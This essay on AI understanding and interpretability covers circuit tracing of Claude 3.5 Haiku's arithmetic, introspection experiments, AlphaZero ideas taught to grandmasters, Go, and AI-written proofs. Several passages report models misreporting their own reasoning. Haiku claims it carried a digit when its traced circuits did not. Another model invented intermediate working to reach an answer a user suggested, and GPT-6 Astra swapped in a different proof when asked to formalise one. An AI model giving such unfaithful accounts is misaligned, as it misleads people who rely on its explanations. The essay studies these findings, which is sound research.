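In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, adds 36 and 59. A language model has too many units to follow one by one, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate part of the model with 30 million artificial units called features. On average, only 235 features are active at each word, and many respond to something that people can name. To label the features involved in addition, the researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the sums for which each feature was active, a method explained in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025).

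For 36 + 59, the features form two main paths. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out its last digit:

| | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| First number | near 36 | ends in 6 |
| Second number | near 60 | ends in 9 |
| Sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

The estimate is 3 too low, but the model still gets the right answer because 95 is the only number in the nineties that ends in 5. The last-digit path performs addition modulo 10. Ameisen and colleagues regard their account as complementary to the clocks that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in other language models.

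Between the two digits and the result there is a feature that recognises the pair, a 6 and a 9. The model has in effect memorised this entry in the addition table, as most people have. Ameisen and colleagues show why it needs such a step. A unit adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is above zero. Let T(a, b) be the total when the digits are a and b. Since each digit makes its own separate contribution,

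T(1, 4) + T(2, 3) = T(1, 3) + T(2, 4)

A unit that detected only sums of 5 would need both totals on the left to be positive. At least one total on the right would then be positive too, so the unit would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Neither of these equals 5, so no unit can detect a sum directly from the digits.

To test their account, the researchers reversed the activity of some features. Reversing "ends in 6" shut down the last-digit path but changed the rough path little, and the model answered 98. Two 9s would give that 8, but the pattern is unreliable, since reversing "ends in 9" produced 91 rather than the 92 that two 6s would give. Reversing the features for rough size disrupted the estimate but didn't affect the last digit.

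The same features work outside arithmetic problems. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 helps the model predict the year, because 1959 plus 36 is 1995. Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, and the model predicted 1998.

They also asked for 36 + 59 in a conversation, and the model answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced how it had reached 95 and found the same two paths as before.

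### Whether a carry could be hiding

The features only approximate the model, so the part they miss could include a carry. They approximate the parts of the model that process information at each word, with a normalised error of 21.7 per cent, so very roughly a fifth of that activity is unexplained. Attention moves information from one word to another, and the researchers copy it from the model without explaining why it connects the words it does. For example, in one multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the model correctly picks answer B, 1945. The tracing leads back to a feature on answer B but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

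Lindsey and colleagues say the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Even then, it captures only a small fraction of what the model is doing.

For this sum, there is some evidence against a hidden carry. In the schoolbook method, the tens digit depends on a carry from the ones. Without it, 3 and 5 make 8, and the answer would be in the eighties. But when the researchers shut down the last-digit path, the answer stayed in the nineties, as one would expect if the tens digit comes from the rough estimate. An untraced part of the model might still have supplied a carry, so this isn't proof.

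People also choose the labels for features, and sometimes choose wrong ones. Ameisen and colleagues at first relied on examples of ordinary text and mistook a feature for adding a 6 and a 9 for one that covers any sum ending in 5. They could correct the label because they had all 10,000 sums to check it against. They suspect that such mistakes are much worse in subjects less orderly than arithmetic.

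### What the false explanation shows

The model's reply is a good explanation of why 36 and 59 make 95, and is false only as an account of what the model did. Someone who knows by heart that 12 × 12 is 144 may explain it to a child by saying that ten twelves are 120 and two more are 24. This shows that the answer is right, which is often what people want when they ask, "How did you get that?" Still, the model used the first person and the past tense to describe steps that apparently never took place.

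One reading is that the model does not understand its own method. This is hard to deny if understanding is a kind of ability. Someone who understood the two-path method could predict its typical mistake, in which a poor estimate makes the tens digit wrong but leaves the last digit right, giving 85 instead of 95. Nothing in the model's reply suggests that it could make this prediction.

The model might still understand addition. It can add, it can explain carrying correctly, and it uses its addition features in tables of costs and astronomical measurements as well as in citations. When it works out (4 + 5) × 3, features that would normally lead it to answer 9 supply the 9 for the multiplication instead. Pascal's brass wheel can only add. Most people would say that a person with all the model's abilities understood addition.

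A third reading is that the model's ability to add has little to do with its ability to explain addition. Lindsey and colleagues think the model learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, while gradient descent shaped the circuits for adding in whatever way produced the right numbers. People who write about addition usually describe carrying, so the model does too, and it would presumably do so however it computed the sum.

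The third reading explains why the first is true and is compatible with the second. It would count against the second only if the model could describe carrying but not do it. Researchers could check by having the model write out its working and then changing a carried 1 to a 0. If the answer dropped from 95 to 85, the model would be using the method it describes, at least when it writes out its working.

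Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar check on the model's written working, using problems where a person had suggested an answer. In a problem that needed the square root of 64, the model wrote 8 regardless of the suggestion. In a harder problem, it worked backwards from the suggested answer and made up an intermediate value that would lead to it. When the researchers changed the suggestion, the working changed to match. A reader with only the text could not have told the real calculation from the invented one.

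### People who misreport their reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published a review called *Telling More Than We Can Know*. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

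Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an older experiment by Norman Maier, which is closer to insight. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. One solution was to fix a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and set a cord in motion as if by accident. Many then found the solution within a minute, but most did not mention the moving cord when he asked how they had thought of it. One of them, a professor of psychology, instead described picturing monkeys swinging through trees.

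Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their own behaviour largely by applying common theories about why people do things. An onlooker would apply the same theories and give the same explanation. When people explain themselves correctly, it is often because the theory happens to be right in that case. The model's reply fits this account well, since anyone guessing how somebody got 95 would guess that they carried the 1.

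Most of the people who solved Maier's problem could not accurately say where the idea came from, but they still had an insight, because they saw that a cord could be a pendulum. So the model's false explanation about carrying is not enough to show that it lacks understanding of addition.

A milder standard would require only accurate reports of the steps a person has in mind. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can often report intermediate results. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people who think aloud report fairly accurately what they are attending to. A woman who says that she carried the 1 usually did carry it, although she can't say how she got 15 from 6 + 9. Her report meets this standard, but the model's doesn't.

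### Planted thoughts

The shoppers would probably have given the same reasons for any pair of stockings they chose. A report should count as self-observation only if changing the internal state it describes would change the report. Conversation alone can't establish this. As Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025) notes, language models learn from text with many examples of people reflecting on their thoughts. A model could therefore talk convincingly about an inner life it lacks.

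In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) avoids the problem by controlling the state himself. He adds the pattern of activity for a known concept to a model's activations and measures the effect on the model's reports about itself. Someone who saw only the conversation would have no way to guess the concept.

The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected the injected concept on about 20 per cent of trials, and less capable models did much worse, according to Transformer's news article on the study, *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’*. The models almost never claimed to detect a thought on trials without an injection, so false alarms do not undermine the success rate. Lindsey told Transformer that the ability emerged without training.

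Naming the concept isn't very impressive in itself, because adding the pattern for a concept makes a model more likely to mention it, as the Golden Gate Bridge experiment showed. Lindsey puts more weight on the model detecting that there is an injected thought at all, which it does before it has written the word and could read it back. A simple mechanism, such as one that reacts to any unusually strong activity, might be enough for this. The model would then be detecting a fact about its own state, as a smoke alarm detects smoke, without necessarily understanding that state.

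Planted thoughts are also very unusual, so the experiment provides little evidence about self-observation in ordinary use. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald tested a more ordinary case in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), using 21 openly available models. Researchers can measure which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability, and can also ask it which one is grammatical. If the model answers by drawing on its own internal state, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model. Song and colleagues found no evidence of this. The models may have been using only general knowledge of English, as an onlooker would.

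### Words that a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the internal states that a model can put into words. Most of their experiments used a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Let **h** be the list of activations at some layer. A small change to **h** affects the activations in the last layer, both at the current word and at later ones. Gurnee and colleagues measured these effects in 1,000 texts and averaged them to get a grid of numbers, J. The model's own final weights, W, turn last-layer activations into a score for every word in its vocabulary. Apart from some rescaling, the method, which they call the Jacobian lens, calculates

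scores = W J **h**

A word scores high if activity like **h** makes the model more likely, in an average context, to output that word now or later. The lens therefore picks out words that the model is ready to output in a suitable context, including many that it never outputs. J-space is the researchers' name for the part of the activity that a small number of these words can describe. It typically holds about 25 words at once and never accounts for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations.

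In one experiment, researchers told the model to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" scored highly just before the answer. When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, the model named rugby. To see whether the J-space mattered more than the rest of the activity, they split the pattern for each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it, and repeated the swap with each part. The inside part made up only 6 or 7 per cent of the pattern's variance, but swapping it put the new item among the model's top five answers on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the outside part.

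Gurnee and colleagues admit that the lens was bound to be connected in some way to what the model says, since they designed it that way. More surprisingly, the same states take part in reasoning. Given the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. "Spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but it scores highly in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced it with "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 problems of this kind, such swaps produced the expected answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

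So if the model reported that it had thought of a spider, the report could come from the same state that led to the answer. The explanation of 36 + 59 had no such connection with the calculation. The lens does reveal some arithmetic. For the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5. Nisbett and Wilson thought people could often report such intermediate results too. A model could have access to all three numbers but not to how it added 4 and 17.

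Other information guides the model without passing through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. When asked what language the passage was in, the model answered "French", and when asked for the word for "hello" in that language, it answered "Bonjour". But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model continued a text whose lines all had about the same width. It broke its own lines in roughly the right place, although no numbers scored highly in the J-space. When the researchers asked for the width, numbers appeared in the J-space and the model answered 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

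Adding two small numbers may also be automatic in this way. Swapping number words worked badly compared with swapping countries, and Gurnee and colleagues can't tell whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or in a form the lens misses. Researchers could apply the lens to 36 + 59 and look for a carried 1. Finding the rough estimate would be harder, because the lens only detects ideas that can be named in a single word, and "somewhere near 92" can't be.

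The researchers also ran their own version of the planted-thought experiment. When they injected no word and began the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought, its most likely next word was "elephant". That word had already scored highly while the model was reading the question, so the answer may not have been pure invention. They then injected other words, such as "lightning", and the model named the injected word on most trials. It didn't say the word at other points in its reply.

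These results are some evidence of self-observation, since the model's report depends on its internal state. But a sceptic can say that the question calls for a word and the model produces the most active one without observing anything. In the elephant trial, the researchers supplied the model's claim to have detected something, so the trial doesn't test the noticing that Lindsey found most interesting.

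### Access and experience

The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes two meanings of "consciousness". A state is access-conscious if it is available for reasoning, speech and the control of action. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. Gurnee and colleagues present the J-space as similar to access consciousness and take no position on how that relates to phenomenal consciousness.

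They borrow the comparison from neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes in the brain work separately, and information becomes available for report when it enters a shared workspace that the other processes can read. Dehaene and Naccache, who developed one version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, discuss the comparison in a commentary that Anthropic invited, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They describe several rounds of exchanges with Lindsey, during which the Anthropic team revised its report partly in response to their queries.

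The resemblance is incomplete. In the brain, signals loop back and forth between regions, while a language model passes information through its layers only once for each word it produces. Gurnee and colleagues also did not find clearly separate specialised processors in the model. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on looping signals will be less impressed by the J-space than someone who thinks it depends only on what information a system can use. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the findings do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

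In an experiment closer to the question of experience, Gurnee and colleagues asked three Claude models to describe their stream of consciousness while suppressing the ten strongest J-space directions at each word, in a limited range of layers. The models still wrote fluently, but their descriptions became more mechanical and detached. The same thing happened when the models described how a person feels on opening a letter from someone they haven't heard from in years, where the models had no experience of their own to report. The change therefore does not show that the suppression cut them off from an experience they normally report.

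## Chess ideas taken from AlphaZero and taught to grandmasters

Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of its arithmetic did not match what happened inside it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, plays chess better than any person but can't explain its moves. Researchers have searched its neural network for ideas that people lack and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players. This makes it possible to follow an idea from a trained system to the people who learn from it.

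### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search program. Given a chess position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. The search program uses these outputs to look ahead. It tries the moves that the network rates highly, then the likely replies, and spends most of its time on the lines of play that look best so far.

AlphaZero starts with random network weights and learns by playing against itself. Because the search looks ahead, it usually finds a better move than the network first suggested. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights so that the network gives the search's move a higher probability and predicts the result of the game more accurately. Later searches start from better suggestions, and the cycle repeats over millions of games.

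AlphaZero is trained without human games, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and the concepts that human players use. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looked instead for ideas in the network that people don't have.

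### Searching for an idea nobody has named

Researchers can use probes to find only what they already know to look for, so Schut and colleagues started from AlphaZero's search instead. For a given position, the search produces one preferred line of play and others that AlphaZero rates lower. They assumed that the preference has a reason, and that this reason appears in the network as a weighted sum of activations that is higher along the preferred line.

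Let **z**ₜ be the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and **w**ₜ the activations after t moves of a weaker one. The researchers looked for a list of weights **v** such that

**v** · **z**ₜ ≥ **v** · **w**ₜ for every t

where the dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. They also made the total size of the weights, |v₁| + |v₂| + ..., as small as possible, which tends to set most of them to zero. In an invented network with three units, the activations might be:

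| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred line, after 1 move | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Preferred line, after 2 moves | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Weaker line, after 1 move | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Weaker line, after 2 moves | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Only unit 2 is higher along the preferred line both times, so the simplest solution gives it all the weight. A list of zeros would also satisfy the formula, so a search like this needs a minimum difference. If a plan is meant to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

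One of the layers the researchers searched has 16,384 units, so there may be a great many ways to satisfy the conditions, and a solution may reflect something peculiar to one position. The flexible maps that could match almost any algorithm to a network carry much the same risk. Schut and colleagues reduced this risk by also comparing the preferred line with weaker lines that branch off later, and then put the candidates through two filters.

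### Two filters

The researchers first filtered the candidate ideas by whether they could help another network. For each idea, they collected positions, which they called prototypes, where the weighted sum was higher along AlphaZero's preferred line than along a weaker one. The student network was a version of AlphaZero saved partway through training that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than a fifth of the prototypes. The researchers trained it to copy the finished version's choices on some prototypes and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained the same student on positions picked at random from AlphaZero's games.

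The student learned much more from the prototypes than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, it did as well on new ones as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. It also got better at random positions, so at least part of what it learned was not specific to the concept.

The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network, and built a set of basic patterns from each group's activations. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately with patterns from AlphaZero's games than with the same number from human games, however many were used. The first filter had removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates and this one removed 27.1 per cent of the rest, so about 17 in 1,000 would survive both.

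Passing this novelty test shows only that a pattern is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of grandmasters' games when both are represented using AlphaZero's own network. A grandmaster might already have had the idea but seldom used it. Schut and colleagues accept that a new concept may be closely related to familiar ones, such as giving up a piece for a long-term advantage.

### Four grandmasters

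All four players held or had held world championship titles. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two players had the same set. In the first phase, they looked for the best move in four puzzles for each concept. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers divided the puzzles between the first and third phases at random, and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. They never told the players what the concepts were.

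In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural way to bring it into play. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, where Black can chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn's advance exposes Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together. White comes out of this trade better with the pawn on h6, but would be lost if the pawn hadn't moved.

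The player solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching and two of four afterwards. The overall results were:

| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The published article gives the last player's improvement as 6 percentage points, although these figures make it 9. The 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, gives that player's scores as 38 and 44 per cent, and the second would fit 7 out of 16.

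The players called the ideas "clever" and "something new", but also "not natural". One described a plan as a "very nice idea which is hard to spot", even after seeing the solution. In another comment, a player explained that a quiet queen move stops a black knight from reaching an important square, protects another square, and prepares a pawn advance that few players would consider because the pawn helps to shelter White's king.

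### How much the scores show

Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 after it. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because with scores rising on eight concepts, falling on two and a total gain of 11 puzzles, it can't be less than about 0.3. The improvement is still unlikely to be pure luck, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure implies, and the researchers call the study a proof of concept.

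A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no control condition, whereas the student network was also trained on random positions for comparison. Someone who has just seen a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may simply learn to expect strange, quiet moves, which would help with any puzzle chosen because AlphaZero's move is hard to find. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but reply that players at this level always look for unobvious ideas, so the effect may be small. That is plausible, but one player's score rose from 0 to 5, and it is hard to know how much of such a change comes from learning a new concept rather than from expecting strange moves.

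The researchers could have checked whether the players learned the particular ideas or something about AlphaZero's style by teaching each player only half of the concepts and testing all of them. If players had improved just as much on the untaught concepts, that would have meant they learned something about its style. Such a test would need more players or more puzzles, and very few people play at this level. Other researchers can't repeat the study exactly, because AlphaZero's code and games are not public. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the method to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero.

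### Where the insight was

AlphaZero could find the bishop move before anyone extracted ideas from it, and it could presumably also handle a changed position, such as one with the pawn back on its starting square. This partly satisfies the view of understanding as an ability, and de Regt and Dieks's criterion of foreseeing consequences without exact calculation. That criterion has a fairly clear meaning in chess because a network can rate a position without following any line of play, although it seemed hard to apply to something that only calculates. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, note that the current Leela network plays at a nearly superhuman level without any search.

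The selection of positions matters, since the student network learned less from random positions taken from the same program's games. The positions themselves don't understand anything, any more than a book of exercises does, but by grouping them the researchers made it possible to notice a pattern that nobody would have noticed in one position alone.

If the improvement was genuine, the grandmasters gained insight. They also gave reasons, which AlphaZero could not do. It had supplied only moves, but the remarks about the queen move mention threats, protection and a future plan. Still, a player could see why each move was good without seeing what the positions had in common. Schut and colleagues tried to describe the concept behind the bishop and queen puzzles, roughly as using short-term threats for long-term and preventive purposes, and admitted that the common element is not obvious.

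The difficulty may be that people lack words for the concepts machines form, and *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) uses this study to argue that they need new ones. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found some evidence of a mismatch between human concepts and those of another chess network that plays at grandmaster level. The network's early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent in deeper layers.

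Daniel Dennett described skill of AlphaZero's kind as "competence without comprehension", an idea he developed in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). A newly hatched cuckoo pushes the other eggs out of the nest. The reason is that its foster parents will then bring all their food to the cuckoo, but the chick does not need to know this. Natural selection favoured the behaviour because it worked, and a biologist may be the first to say why. Dennett called such reasons free-floating rationales. The weakness on h6 would be the reason for AlphaZero's bishop move in the same sense, since training favoured moves that led to wins and people put the reason into words.

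The comparison with a cuckoo chick probably makes AlphaZero seem too simple. Nobody has reason to think that the chick has an internal state that stands for competition over food, whereas McGrath and colleagues found activity in AlphaZero's network that matches human chess concepts. Dennett could easily accept this, because he thought that comprehension is made up of competences and comes in degrees. On that view, AlphaZero comprehends a little of what it is doing, and would comprehend more if it could also explain a plan or compare it with another.

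### Whether AlphaZero passes a test for understanding

The study fits between two of the roles that Krenn and colleagues proposed for computers in science, the microscope and the muse. Simulations of the coronavirus's spike protein acted as a microscope by revealing unexpected functions of the sugars on its surface. A program searching for quantum experiment designs acted as a muse when it found one that produced far more entanglement (a link between particles) than expected. The researchers worked out the principle behind that design and can now use the principle without the program.

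Krenn and colleagues list looking inside a trained model as one way to find inspiration, and they mention early work on AlphaZero. They were dissatisfied that this work had recovered only concepts people already knew, and they called extracting unknown ones the most important challenge. Schut and colleagues took up that challenge, using AlphaZero as the source of inspiration, and grandmasters turned its moves into understanding.

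The third role is an agent of understanding, and Krenn and colleagues consider either of two conditions sufficient for it. The first is that the machine meets de Regt and Dieks's criterion and can use the consequences it foresees in a new context. The second is that it "can transfer its understanding to a human expert". They combine these ideas in a test where a teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a human student. A referee then questions the student and the teacher separately. If the referee can't tell the quality of their explanations apart in a variety of contexts, the teacher has understanding.

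Four human experts apparently learned something from AlphaZero, but this is weak evidence that it satisfies the second condition, because the researchers did most of the teaching. AlphaZero supplied the moves, while the researchers found the concepts, discarded nearly all of them, and chose the examples and the order of the lessons. AlphaZero would also fail the full test, because it could answer the referee's questions only with another move and an estimate of who is winning, whereas the grandmaster can talk about weak squares.

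A more general objection to the second condition is that a good textbook transfers understanding to its readers but has none itself. The full test handles this case quite well, because the referee also questions the teacher, and a textbook can't answer a question its author did not foresee. But the test would not exclude a machine that had absorbed all the textbooks and answered every question from them. Searle would say that such a machine passes without understanding, like his Chinese room, and Krenn and colleagues would have to reply that success in the test is the only evidence anyone has that other people understand.

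AlphaZero also differs from a textbook in two ways that favour it. First, it can respond to positions it has never met. Schut and colleagues suggest that future players could try their own moves against it, which would let them find out why their plans fail. Second, we can attribute the understanding in a textbook to its author, whereas nobody wrote AlphaZero's ideas, and the researchers who prepared the lessons could not have invented them.

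People can get ideas from something that has none, so the fact that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero does not show that AlphaZero understood what they learned. Kepler learned from the positions of Mars that its orbit is an ellipse, which no one had understood before him. AlphaZero is a better source of chess ideas than Mars is of astronomy because training has already selected its moves for being good, but that selection required only that the moves win games.

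### Engines that explain themselves

If a chess program could explain its own moves, researchers would not need to prepare the lessons. Bhaskar and colleagues connected the Leela network to a small language model, which can use Leela's activations as it writes. They first trained the connection on questions about the board, such as which pieces can give check, and then showed the system some explanations written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger model. The system then improved in rounds, through a version of AlphaZero's training in which the search produces words as well as moves. In each round, it analysed the positions that its best candidate moves would lead to, combined the results into an explanation of why one move was better than the others, and trained on that explanation.

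After seven rounds, the system's estimated rating was 2697, close to the 2730 of a typical grandmaster in fast online games. Another language model judged its explanations to be nearly as coherent as those of GPT-5.6 Sol. The system is a more promising candidate for the test that Krenn and colleagues describe, but strong moves and coherent explanations don't guarantee that the explanations give the real reasons for the moves.

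Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, shows how little an explanation may convey. She had a small language model explain its moves in endgame puzzles, removed every direct mention of the move, and had a different model try to identify it. In one comparison, the second model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time from the board alone, 7.3 per cent with the edited explanation, and 68 per cent with the unedited one. The last figure was higher largely because the unedited text named the move. The models were older and weaker than the best available in 2026, so newer ones may do better.

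Newer language models still have trouble with engine moves. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) showed language models the positions that arise after a good move and after a worse one. The models had to name a property found only in the good positions. The researchers then tested the property on new positions, including some in which White or Black had played the good move but later lost the advantage. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" might fit the first few positions but fail on these. A property's score was its lowest accuracy on any of the three groups.

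Claude Fable 5 scored 3.1 per cent when asked directly, and 29.6 per cent when it first proposed general properties and a program kept only those more common in winning positions than in losing ones. This is a large improvement, but tossing a coin for each position would score higher, averaging about 35 per cent. Fifteen titled players preferred the explanations from the second method in 60 per cent of comparisons, though the margin of error includes an even split. The players only judged the explanations, so the result doesn't show whether anyone would learn from them. Press and Golubev also don't claim that a successful property was the engine's reason for the move.

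### Go players after AlphaGo

More evidence about learning from machines comes from the board game Go, where AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In one game it played a move that its team thought a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human players have since improved by breaking with traditional strategies.

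Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured what they call tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is high when the outcomes of several fights depend on one another, so one move can affect many parts of the board. They estimated it by placing extra stones at random and using a Go engine to see which areas changed hands together. Professionals now play with more tension than before 2016, at a level close to that of one strong engine, but the increase began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo's victory. Cerioli and colleagues connect the early part of the increase with the first programs to use tree search, but these were much weaker than AlphaGo, and professionals may have had other reasons to change their style.

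Records of games also can't show how well players understand the ideas they have adopted. A professional may memorise an opening from an engine and play it perfectly without knowing why it works, in which case Dennett's phrase would apply to the professional as well. This lack of understanding would become visible when an opponent changed the move order and the memorised reply was a mistake.

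## Proofs and discoveries produced by AI systems

Mathematicians can have a correct proof of a theorem without knowing why the theorem is true, just as a Go player who has memorised an opening may know that a move works without knowing why. In 2026, AI systems produced hundreds of long proofs, and mathematicians have had to work out afterwards which ideas make them succeed.

### Knowing that and seeing why

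The first four odd numbers, 1, 3, 5 and 7, add up to 16, or 4². In general, the first n odd numbers add up to n². One way to prove this is by induction, which means showing that the claim holds for the first case, and that if it holds for one case it also holds for the next. The first odd number is 1, which is 1². Now suppose that the first k odd numbers add up to k². The next odd number is 2k + 1, and

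k² + 2k + 1 = (k + 1)²

so the claim also holds for k + 1. It therefore holds for 2, for 3, and so on forever.

Another proof uses a square of dots. Here is the square for n = 4, with a digit in place of each dot:

```
1 2 3 4
2 2 3 4
3 3 3 4
4 4 4 4
```

There is one 1, three 2s, five 3s and seven 4s. To enlarge a square with k dots on each side, we add k dots down one side, k along the bottom and one in the corner, for a total of 2k + 1. The odd numbers add up to squares because each is the number of dots in the border that turns one square into the next.

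Many people accept the induction but see why the theorem is true only when they look at the dots. The border also appears in the algebra as 2k + 1, and a practised reader may notice it without a picture. Someone who has noticed it can use the same idea for cubes. Wrapping a layer around three faces of a single small cube takes 7 more small cubes, and the next two layers take 19 and 37, so 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 = 4³.

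### Thurston and the four colour theorem

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the mathematician William Thurston argued that mathematicians aim to advance human understanding of mathematics, and that proving theorems is only part of this. He drew one example from his own career. As a young man he quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, and wrote them up in a style that few people could follow. Within a few years most researchers had left the subject, although he thought plenty remained to be done. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into sharing the ideas behind his results, and that subject grew.

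Thurston also discussed the four colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with the help of a computer. According to the theorem, four colours are enough for any flat map if regions that share a border must have different colours. Suppose that some maps need five colours, and take one with as few regions as possible. If it had a region with only three neighbours, we could shrink that region away, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the region back in a colour its neighbours don't use. So the smallest map that needs five colours can't contain such a region. Appel and Haken found nearly 2,000 more complicated arrangements and showed that any such map would have to contain at least one of them. They then used the computer to show that none of them can occur in it either, so no map needs five colours.

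The computer proof of the four colour theorem took more than a thousand hours to run, and nobody could check all of it by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the theorem therefore rested partly on something like an experiment. Defenders of the proof could point out that people also make mistakes in long calculations, probably more often than computers do. Thurston thought that the controversy had little to do with doubts about correctness, and that people wanted to understand why the theorem was true as well as know that it was. In 2005 Georges Gonthier used a proof checker to verify a version of the proof. This removed most of the remaining doubt, but mathematicians still have no short explanation of why four colours are enough, which supports Thurston's view. They understand the proof's strategy, but not why it succeeds in every one of so many cases.

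### What a proof checker certifies

Lean, the proof checker that AI companies mostly use, is a programming language in which people or machines can write theorems and proofs as code. A small program checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from earlier steps. If a proof passes, mathematicians can be almost certain that the theorem, as written in the code, is true.

People still have to check that the code states the theorem they meant. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 is 0 if both numbers are declared to be natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), so a careless translation into Lean can change the claim.

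A Lean proof does not show that the corresponding proof in ordinary language is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 this equals −1 and the original expression equals 1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is correct, but the original argument is still wrong.

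In another test, the original argument was correct, but the model still replaced it. The theorem is that a certain quantity, a² + 2b² + c² in the simplest case, is never negative. The original proof changes coordinates to eliminate b, while the model's proof uses only the fact that every term is already a square. Readers of the Lean code would learn something missing from the original proof, and the model's proof is arguably the better explanation in this case.

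### A fluid that speeds up without limit

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water and air. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize, asks whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, where the equations break down. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that about 10,000 agents running an unreleased model had found such a flow in 88 hours.

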